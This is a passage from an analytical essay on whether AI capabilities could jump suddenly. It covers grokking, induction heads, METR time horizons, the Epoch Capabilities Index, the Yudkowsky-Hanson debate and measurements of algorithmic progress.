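Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped during the third phase, when the general method was already in place. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorized answers had been masking that method. The networks did not grok when trained without weight decay or a similar pressure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes a three-stage process in two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies the network does not need.

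A second example is parity, a task in which a network must learn to tell whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions is odd or even. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by one of the researchers who studied this task, shows the error falling abruptly while the weights on the relevant positions grow more gradually. The post compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle, whose jump height rises continuously with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

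These results support the skeptics' view that smooth change underlies a jump. They are less useful for predicting jumps, because Nanda's team could identify the key frequencies only after the network had finished learning. Someone watching the first 5,000 passes without knowing what to look for would have seen a network that had memorized its examples and stopped improving.

Language models also change suddenly during training. Today's models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention heads. An attention head determines, for each token, how much information to take from each earlier token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of heads that together continue repeated patterns. The first records which token came before each token. The second, called an induction head, uses this record to find earlier appearances of the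 current token and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie, the pair makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie".

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short window early on. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Changing the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement to that time too. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only correlational.

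The induction-head change happens during the training of a single model, whereas the jumps in Wei's survey are between models of different sizes. Small and large models both go through this change early in training, so it creates no gap between one generation and the next. A sudden change during training matters for takeoff mainly if it happens so late, or needs such a large model, that earlier generations never reach it.

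### Jumps that survive a smoother score

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, advises checking whether a claimed jump still appears when the scoring method, test examples or prompt changes, and whether a mechanism inside the network explains it. Several studies since 2024 have run some of these checks, mostly on small models.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The paper proposes defining emergence by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models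 with a lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes this definition. Defining emergence by loss partly supports the skeptics, because researchers can predict loss. But so far they have learned the loss at which an ability appears only by reaching it.

Training starts from random weights, so chance can also lead two models with the same design and data to different abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that on some tasks such models fall into two clusters, those that succeed and those that fail, with few in between. The clusters remained when the researchers scored answers by a continuous measure, the loss on the answer's worst token, instead of by exact match.

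Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied this more closely in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each from ten random starts. In one task the model had to continue a repeated list of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very small for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, a gap of only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The jump came at different times in different runs. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

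To find the cause, the researchers took each attention head's pattern of attention from just after the leap and imposed it on the copy of the model saved just before. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the later performance. The earlier copy could already do almost everything the task needed except attend to the right parts of the input.

Here the probability of a single token, which is a continuous measure, jumped within less than 1% of training, so the Stanford team's explanation does not cover this case. The average over many runs is still fairly smooth, because a model of each size has some probability of learning the task by a given step, and that probability rises with size. But the average is of little help in forecasting a single large model, because a developer who trains a very expensive model once gets only one run.

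Another kind of jump must be sharp for mathematical reasons. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve, at a given difficulty, with fewer than a certain number of layers. Scoring the task differently cannot smooth out this jump. The jump is still predictable, because anyone who knows the required number of layers can say in advance which models will fail.

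### Forecasting when an ability will appear

For preparation, predictability matters more than the shape of the curve. In a discussion of the Stanford paper *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter compared two claims. The first was that language models will suddenly become competent hackers at 10^28 operations of training compute, and the second was that they will do so at some level nobody can predict. The commenter found the second far more worrying.

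Much of that discussion was about whether smoother scores help to predict anything. One participant noted that anybody can turn a rising curve into a straight line in hindsight by choosing the right scale, which is different from predicting the curve. A defender of the paper predicted that progress on most tests will keep looking continuous if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score. A critic responded by asking what anyone had successfully forecast with softer scores such as edit distance in the two and a half years since people first used them to explain the jumps away. If the defender's prediction came true, it would answer the charge that the scores were chosen after the fact, but it would still not help anyone predict when a model will be able to hack into a computer.

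The most successful forecasts so far concern induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time a simplified transformer takes to form such a head grows with the square of the input text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the timing in individual runs. He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and watched for the first head of the pair, which records the previous token. The models formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they later gained the full ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

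Howe then tried to make his simple rule fail. He trained models on an artificial language in which the first head was useful for other reasons, and he blocked the models from developing the full ability. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule that required several signs of the mechanism together raised none.

This is one researcher's work on very small models, and it requires a named ability with a known precursor. Nobody has a comparable list of precursors for the abilities that worry people most. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internal workings of models, says that testing partly trained models gives only limited assurance about the finished one if abilities can appear after a little more training. The review considers understanding these transitions necessary for reliably predicting dangerous abilities.

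### Parts of tasks and whole tasks

Skeptics can fairly say that in many reported jumps a smoother quantity was improving all along. In grokking, that quantity was hidden in the weights. In GPT-3's arithmetic, it appeared when researchers counted correct digits or asked more questions. The post that opened the LessWrong discussion treats this as some evidence against the idea that understanding arrives all at once, which it links to expectations of foom. One commenter thought it very weak evidence, and the remaining jumps in single-token probabilities support his view somewhat.

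Proponents can reply that an AI's practical effects depend on whether it finishes the task. Suppose that breaking into a protected computer takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. The Windows on Theory post makes the same point about long chains of reasoning, and adds that people often don't know how to break a real task into simpler parts until they have solved it, in which case they can give partial credit only in hindsight.

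In a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion, a writer who is evidently Gwern argues that the overall loss curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, one for each thing a model learns. Both sides can therefore be looking at the same data. Skeptics can add that the abilities in these studies, such as adding three-digit numbers or continuing a list, are narrow, and that none of them amounted to years of progress in AI as a whole. A sharp jump in overall capability would require many abilities to arrive together, or one that unlocks many others.

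How much the threshold matters also depends on whether a person can do the steps the AI can't. If an AI can do nineteen of the twenty steps in an office task, a person can do the last one, so the AI is valuable long before it can do the whole job. The smoother measure then predicts its economic effect fairly well. But an AI acting against its developers' wishes has nobody to finish the job for it. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of designing a pathogen, where an AI that can do 90% of the work might be tolerable but one that can do all of it would be deadly.

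## Whether the best models have improved without jumps

The abrupt gains described so far were mostly in single skills, and many were in small models. The record of the strongest commercial models is more relevant to takeoff, and researchers have now tested those models in comparable ways for several years. To tell whether that record contains a jump, we need to decide how large a gain counts as one. We also need to know how often other technologies jump, to judge how surprising it would be to find none.

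### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for breaks in 38 trends across about 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each break by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Twenty trends had at least one break of ten years or more. Some trends were so short or noisy that a departure from the best-guess line meant little, so the researchers also judged which breaks fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a break of a hundred years or more that passed this test.

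*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces those breaks to ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working telegraph cables under the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and a ceramic that superconducted at a record temperature. On average, a trend had about one such break per thousand years, and about 1.4% of new data points produced one. These breaks accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. The figures are closer to upper limits than to typical values, because the researchers looked for trends they suspected of jumping.

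Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. The best chess programs improved steadily between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the contest's very short trend.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Planes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for the fastest crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, and the speed record for carrying a military payload across jumped by about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Before 1919, anyone who watched only the crossing record would have seen ships getting slightly faster. Grace thinks someone who followed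 rockets could have forecast the similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. For AI, the counterpart of range might be the ability to finish a whole job without help.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known record of this kind for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the average of their successful times. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where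 the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. It found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

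| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Months ahead of a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 19 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | at least 21 |

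Most of the horizons are METR's. The o1 figure is from journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In March 2026, METR lowered some recent values by up to 20% after finding a mistake in its fitting. The last column is a simple calculation of how early each model arrived, compared with a trend that starts at GPT-4's horizon and doubles every seven months.

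These leads are tiny on AI Impacts' scale, where a "moderate" break is a ten-year lead. Ten years of seven-month doublings would turn a horizon of one hour into about 70 years of full-time work, and nobody could time people on tasks that long. Finding no "moderate" break on this chart is therefore almost no evidence against jumps. A two-year lead would be enough to upset people's preparations, and at the old pace that takes an elevenfold rise in the horizon. The central estimates show no such rise from one release to the next. The horizon did rise that much between GPT-4 and o1, but they were released 21 months apart, with several other models in between.

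Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. She attributes the width partly to the shortage of very long tasks, many of which have guessed human times instead of measured ones. At the bottom of the interval, Opus 4.6 is no better than Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. At the top, it is about three years ahead of the old trend, with nearly two of those years gained in the ten weeks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so its chart can neither confirm nor rule out a jump in the 2026 models.

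The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its time-horizon estimates for the same models also changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5.

Two outside analysts have since reworked the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. Errors like that shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

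The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the time they take people doubles. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range. Later models have advanced through the harder range without slowing down, so the chart probably understates how much progress has sped up since 2024.

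### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on the quirks of any single benchmark. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about eight points a year.

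Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher. At 15 points a year, the gain would have been about 16 points, so Astra was at most a month ahead of that pace. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the pre-2024 pace would be 80 points, about twice the gain from GPT-4 to Astra.

The index also agrees fairly well with METR's chart. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points a year means the horizon doubles every four months. Both measurements use tasks that a computer can grade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

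### A jump in level and a change of slope

A trend can break through a jump in level or a change in pace. Suppose an index rises eight points a year. If a new model lands 24 points above the trend line and progress then continues at eight points a year, the index has jumped ahead by three years of progress. If the pace instead doubles to sixteen points a year, there is no jump, but the index gains one year on its old trend every year and is three years ahead after three years. In general, progress at *r* times the old rate adds *r* − 1 years of lead every year.

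The table of horizons seems to show a change of slope. The lead over the old trend line grew from 4 months to 19 in little more than a year, and several releases contributed to it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

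The skeptics' argument counts against jumps in level. If small increases in compute bring small increases in ability, no single model should be years ahead of the trend. The argument does not rule out a change in the rate of progress, and one appears to have occurred since 2024. The pretraining formulas did not predict this change because they describe how loss falls with compute, not how fast developers will find new uses for compute. Rapid progress without a jump is still enough for a fast takeoff. AI Impacts concedes that if AI improves itself, each step would be only a little faster than the last, which is not strictly a discontinuity but could look much like one from outside.

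### Four candidates for a jump

**Reasoning models.** OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, was widely seen as a new kind of model. It was about four months ahead of the earlier trend on METR's measure, and about four months ahead of the pre-2024 trend on Epoch's index. Neither lead is a jump in any sense that matters for takeoff.

The larger effect was on the pace of later progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's time horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR used then. Greenblatt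 saw no very large jump, even though developers had enormously scaled up reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest candidate for a jump in the spring of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May that results on its cyber tasks were running ahead of the earlier trend. The institute estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every four months. If cyber ability grows at a similar pace, a model with twice the expected horizon is about four months ahead of the trend, and a model would need about 64 times the expected horizon to be two years ahead.

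Mythos looks less exceptional on broader measures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, points out that it was not far off trend on the Epoch index. He also considers 50% success a low bar. According to Naam, Mythos had a horizon of about four hours at 80% success, which leaves many of METR's tasks unsolved.

Part of the apparent step may come from the order in which companies release models. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw results for three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who sees only public models can argue for one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are added, and that the points then look like a steeper line. When a company holds back its best models, the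 public can mistake a change of slope for a jump, and could also miss a real jump for months.

**ARC-AGI-3** tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, from Opus 4.6. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then scored Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September, using the same general-purpose software around the model. Astra reached 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context, so that score partly reflects the software as well as the model.

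No earlier trend existed, so nobody can say how many months ahead of one the result was. AI Impacts excludes such cases because the first progress on any new measure would count as infinitely many years' worth of progress. A smooth exponential roughly fits the scores if they are converted to odds, but this is weak evidence of a trend, because nobody proposed that scale beforehand and three points will lie close to some simple curve. A score of 0.5% is odds of about 1 to 200, and 62.7% is odds of about 1.7 to 1. Counted from March, the odds of success roughly tripled every month in both intervals. Counted from February, when Opus 4.6 came out, the increase in the first interval was nearer to a doubling each month.

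**Answering without written reasoning.** The candidate for a jump that comes closest to years of progress has had less attention. An earlier study, *Think Fast*, measured the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out any steps. Its median forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same group, puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. If 30 minutes is about right, Astra reached the level forecast for the end of the decade some three years early, within months of the last data in the forecast.

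Unlike with ARC-AGI-3, the trend line existed before the result. But the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra nearly exhausts the tasks. The measure also covers only one aspect of a model's ability. In Grace's survey, measures of secondary features jumped more often than measures of a technology's main purpose. A three-year jump in unwritten reasoning, alongside an Epoch score only a month ahead of trend, fits that pattern.

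### Readings since September 2026

The strongest recent evidence of a change in pace is METR's November report on Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, gives the main estimate, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at that rate puts the company about eleven months ahead of where its earlier pace would have taken it. METR thinks the use of AI in research explains most of the speedup.

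METR called its estimate very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. OpenAI's figures, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show much less acceleration. Its frontier models gained 16.4 index points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 for the period since late 2024.

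On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of measurements that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success takes judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

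On ordinary work at the AI companies, models appear less capable than extrapolations from the Epoch index suggest, and may be improving more slowly. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the horizons extrapolated from the index are 41 and 33 times as long. He also found that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. But the work itself may have changed. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in March and 46% in the latest figures, and that OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

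### How proponents of fast takeoff read the record

Fast-takeoff proponents can object that "on trend" now means very little, because analysts who can redraw the trend after each surprise will never find a jump. In early 2025 the trend was a doubling every seven months. When models beat it, analysts fitted a steeper line starting in 2024 and found the newer models close to that one. Whether the Royal Navy's warships had jumped at all also depended on the choice of trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

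The objection has force, though it applies less to METR than to its readers. METR chose an exponential in 2025 because it fit the data since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That choice committed METR to a trend before the models of 2026 existed. The leads in the table are measured against that original trend, and they grew to a year and a half by February 2026. A skeptic who cites the smooth 2025 trend should count that lead as a failed prediction.

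Forecasts written down beforehand are the fairest test, and most were too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of that year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she considered that forecast much too conservative. Greenblatt, whose faster scenario for 2025 had failed, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. These misses are evidence against reading smooth curves as a constant rate of progress, but they don't show that any one model made a sudden jump.

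Proponents can also draw on Grace's survey. Fifteen of her 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, technologies rarely speed up sharply without jumping, and AI since 2024 would be an exception. The skeptics can answer that AI's speed-up was too gradual to belong with those fifteen, which is plausible because the leads in the table are so spread out.

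Yudkowsky's point that precursors need not have proportionate effects also applies to this record. Cars were poor for decades, and people kept using horses until cars became good enough, then replaced them quickly. The problem is worst for work that takes judgment, such as choosing what to research next, because such work has almost no reliable scores. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. If a jump came first on such tasks, people would have no agreed earlier trend to compare it with.

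## Whether one key insight could produce a jump

The record of the strongest models covers one way of building AI, pretraining on human text followed by reinforcement learning. A proponent of fast takeoff can accept that record and still expect a jump, because somebody might find a different method that works far better. Skeptics answer with their second premise, that deep learning has advanced without one decisive insight. This premise is harder to defend than the one about smooth curves.

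### A simple core or a large store of knowledge

In his debate with Hanson, which began in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the design of the thinking system, and that a few deep insights would supply the right design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023) collects both men's predictions from some 700 pages of the debate. Yudkowsky estimated in one place that about ten insights were missing, and in another that only one or two important ones were. He also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

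These beliefs together imply a jump. If only a few ideas are missing and desktop computers are already powerful enough, whoever finds the last idea can turn a weak system into a superhuman one without buying more hardware. Yudkowsky also expected the project that found the idea to keep the gains, because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that one could hardly use another's discoveries.

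Hanson thought future AI would get its abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", where content means what people have accumulated in books, skills, habits and institutions. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people who were given better brains but left isolated in a forest. He agreed that large insights exist but thought their sizes follow something like a power law, with many small ones and very few large ones. In his view, one group's discovery can't take it very far ahead, because a mind that depends on so much content grows through contributions from many groups.

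Yudkowsky answered that humans had outcompeted species with millions of years' head start because humans had the right architecture. He later cited AlphaGo Zero as support, a 2017 program that learned to play superhuman Go without studying human games. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, since his view had always been compatible with narrow tools improving quickly without much content.

AI Impacts found the simple-core idea a weak reason to expect a jump. People have invented many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps have been rare, so anyone who expects a jump on these grounds needs some reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among those inventions. AI Impacts also raised the possibility that deep learning already is the simple idea. In that case the remaining work is mostly gathering enough hardware, which people would ordinarily expect to happen gradually.

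### How the two men's predictions turned out

1a3orn scored each topic by asking whose readers the following fifteen years would have surprised more.

| Topic | Hanson | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts | A promising route to AI | Almost no chance of working | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first | Simulated copies of human brains, by a small margin | AI that people design | Yudkowsky, though both men were very unsure |
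| Passing learned content between AIs | Easy once designs converge | Very hard | Hanson |
| Using one project's improvements in another | Common | Rare | Hanson |
| Compute and algorithms | Hardware matters a great deal | Algorithms matter much more | Hanson |
| Accumulated human knowledge | Extremely important | The right design can skip much of it | Unclear |
| Number of insights needed | Many, mostly small | A handful | Hanson, on one reading |

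Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, and that readers who weighted the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

The rows about sharing matter most for takeoff because they bear on whether a discoverer keeps the lead. AI designs have converged on the Transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and language. Content can be shared too. For example, people can average the weights of two image generators that started from the same model and get a sensible combination of both.

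On compute, 1a3orn pointed to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. Its developers' main achievement was to run their code on GPUs, which let them train a much larger network. The compute used in training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. A commenter objected that nobody in 2008, Yudkowsky included, would have been surprised that a working algorithm works better on more hardware. That is fair, but 1a3orn made the stronger claim that algorithms without huge compute had achieved approximately nothing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that a 1996 desktop could run human-level intelligence.

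Other readers doubted that anyone could score the debate. One thought 1a3orn had read predictions into Hanson's words that Hanson would not accept. Another wrote that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may have been astrology. Yudkowsky has claimed GPT-3 as a success for his view, saying he had told Hanson that one general design should work across many domains. He remembered using the example that humans have no "Car Design Cortex", but 1a3orn searched the debate and could not find it.

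The most useful disagreement was about how many insights an advance requires. 1a3orn cited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter replied that the idea behind the Transformer was very simple, that GPT-3 had needed between zero and two new ideas beyond GPT-2, and that GPT-4 was mostly more compute and a lot of engineering. On this view, the first system to reach a new level tends to be full of hacks, which people later remove. 1a3orn admitted some confusion and separated several questions, concluding that Hanson seemed right that many people in many places would make the improvements, and that Yudkowsky seemed closer to right that the final design would be elegant.

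If GPT-3 needed almost no new ideas, that counts against Hanson's picture of endless small insights. It doesn't help the case for a jump, though, because the gain came from compute, which competitors can also buy. Deep learning gives some support to the simple-core view's claim that the key idea is simple, but little to its claim that whoever finds the idea leaps ahead.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

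Better algorithms matter as well as compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as using better algorithms or data to reach the same capability with less training compute. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is that software progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. If hundreds of refinements produced that total, the skeptics' second premise is right.

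In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) undid improvements to a small modern Transformer and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains together predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlapped.

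The team then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about eightfold when the target loss was easy to reach and 29-fold when it was harder. Extending the curves, they estimated 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. For 2023 levels they split the total advantage over the LSTM like this:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352.
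- Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data was worth 3.7.
- Everything else they counted was worth 2.6.

The factors multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a log scale, where successive factors add, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the Transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%. Gundlach's team concluded that algorithmic progress is more punctuated than smooth exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare architecture changes.

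A single switch to Transformers could explain why earlier researchers found a steady yearly rate. If developers make the switch and invent nothing afterwards, but their compute keeps growing, the advantage over LSTMs grows too, so anyone who uses LSTMs as the reference will record algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach's team calculated that one fixed Transformer design, trained with ever more compute, appears to improve by 63% a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary Transformers.

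Their largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation, and small errors in the LSTM's curve would change them a lot. Ho's total is also 6.5 times theirs. But even a much smaller Transformer effect would cast doubt on the premise about "many modest refinements", at least as a description of pretraining up to 2023.

The same result helps explain why the Transformer, a very large insight, produced no visible leap. Its 77-fold advantage in 2017 equals about three years of growth in training compute at the 4.1-fold annual rate the team cites, but developers were not yet training at the scale where the advantage is greatest. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Much of the Transformer's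 benefit therefore arrived only as fast as developers increased their spending.

That buffer may now be gone. Alexander expects that if someone invents a new method in 2030, any leading developer willing to commit to it could quickly train brain-sized models with it. Gundlach's team adds that such a method may look only modestly useful, or even harmful, in small experiments, so researchers could overlook it until someone pays for a large run. A developer might then discover most of the gain at once. Forethought, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, treats the importance of such methods as weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to project the scale of future progress.

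### How fast others catch up

Estimates of recent progress in efficiency differ widely because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. This range measures how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model, and it includes gains from training after pretraining. A critic replied that the result depends on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. Without those models, the critic expected a figure close to the older estimate of about threefold a year.

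Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argued that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and its proper tuning, probably add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributed the rest of algorithmic progress to better data, code that uses chips more fully, and methods such as reinforcement learning that don't fit an efficiency measure. To check this, he looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, code optimization 2.5 and better data 8. He has no experience training language models and offered this split only as plausible.

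In a takeoff, the catch-up rate indicates how quickly a lead loses its value. If the compute needed to match the leader falls threefold a year, a rival who arrives six months later needs about 58% of the leader's compute. At 16-fold a year the rival needs a quarter, and at 60-fold about an eighth. These figures support the skeptics' view, because a discovery quickly stops giving its owner an advantage if rivals learn of it or reach the same result independently.

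The leading AI companies are also close together. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the capabilities index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. However, a company that keeps a discovery secret could be further ahead than its released models suggest.

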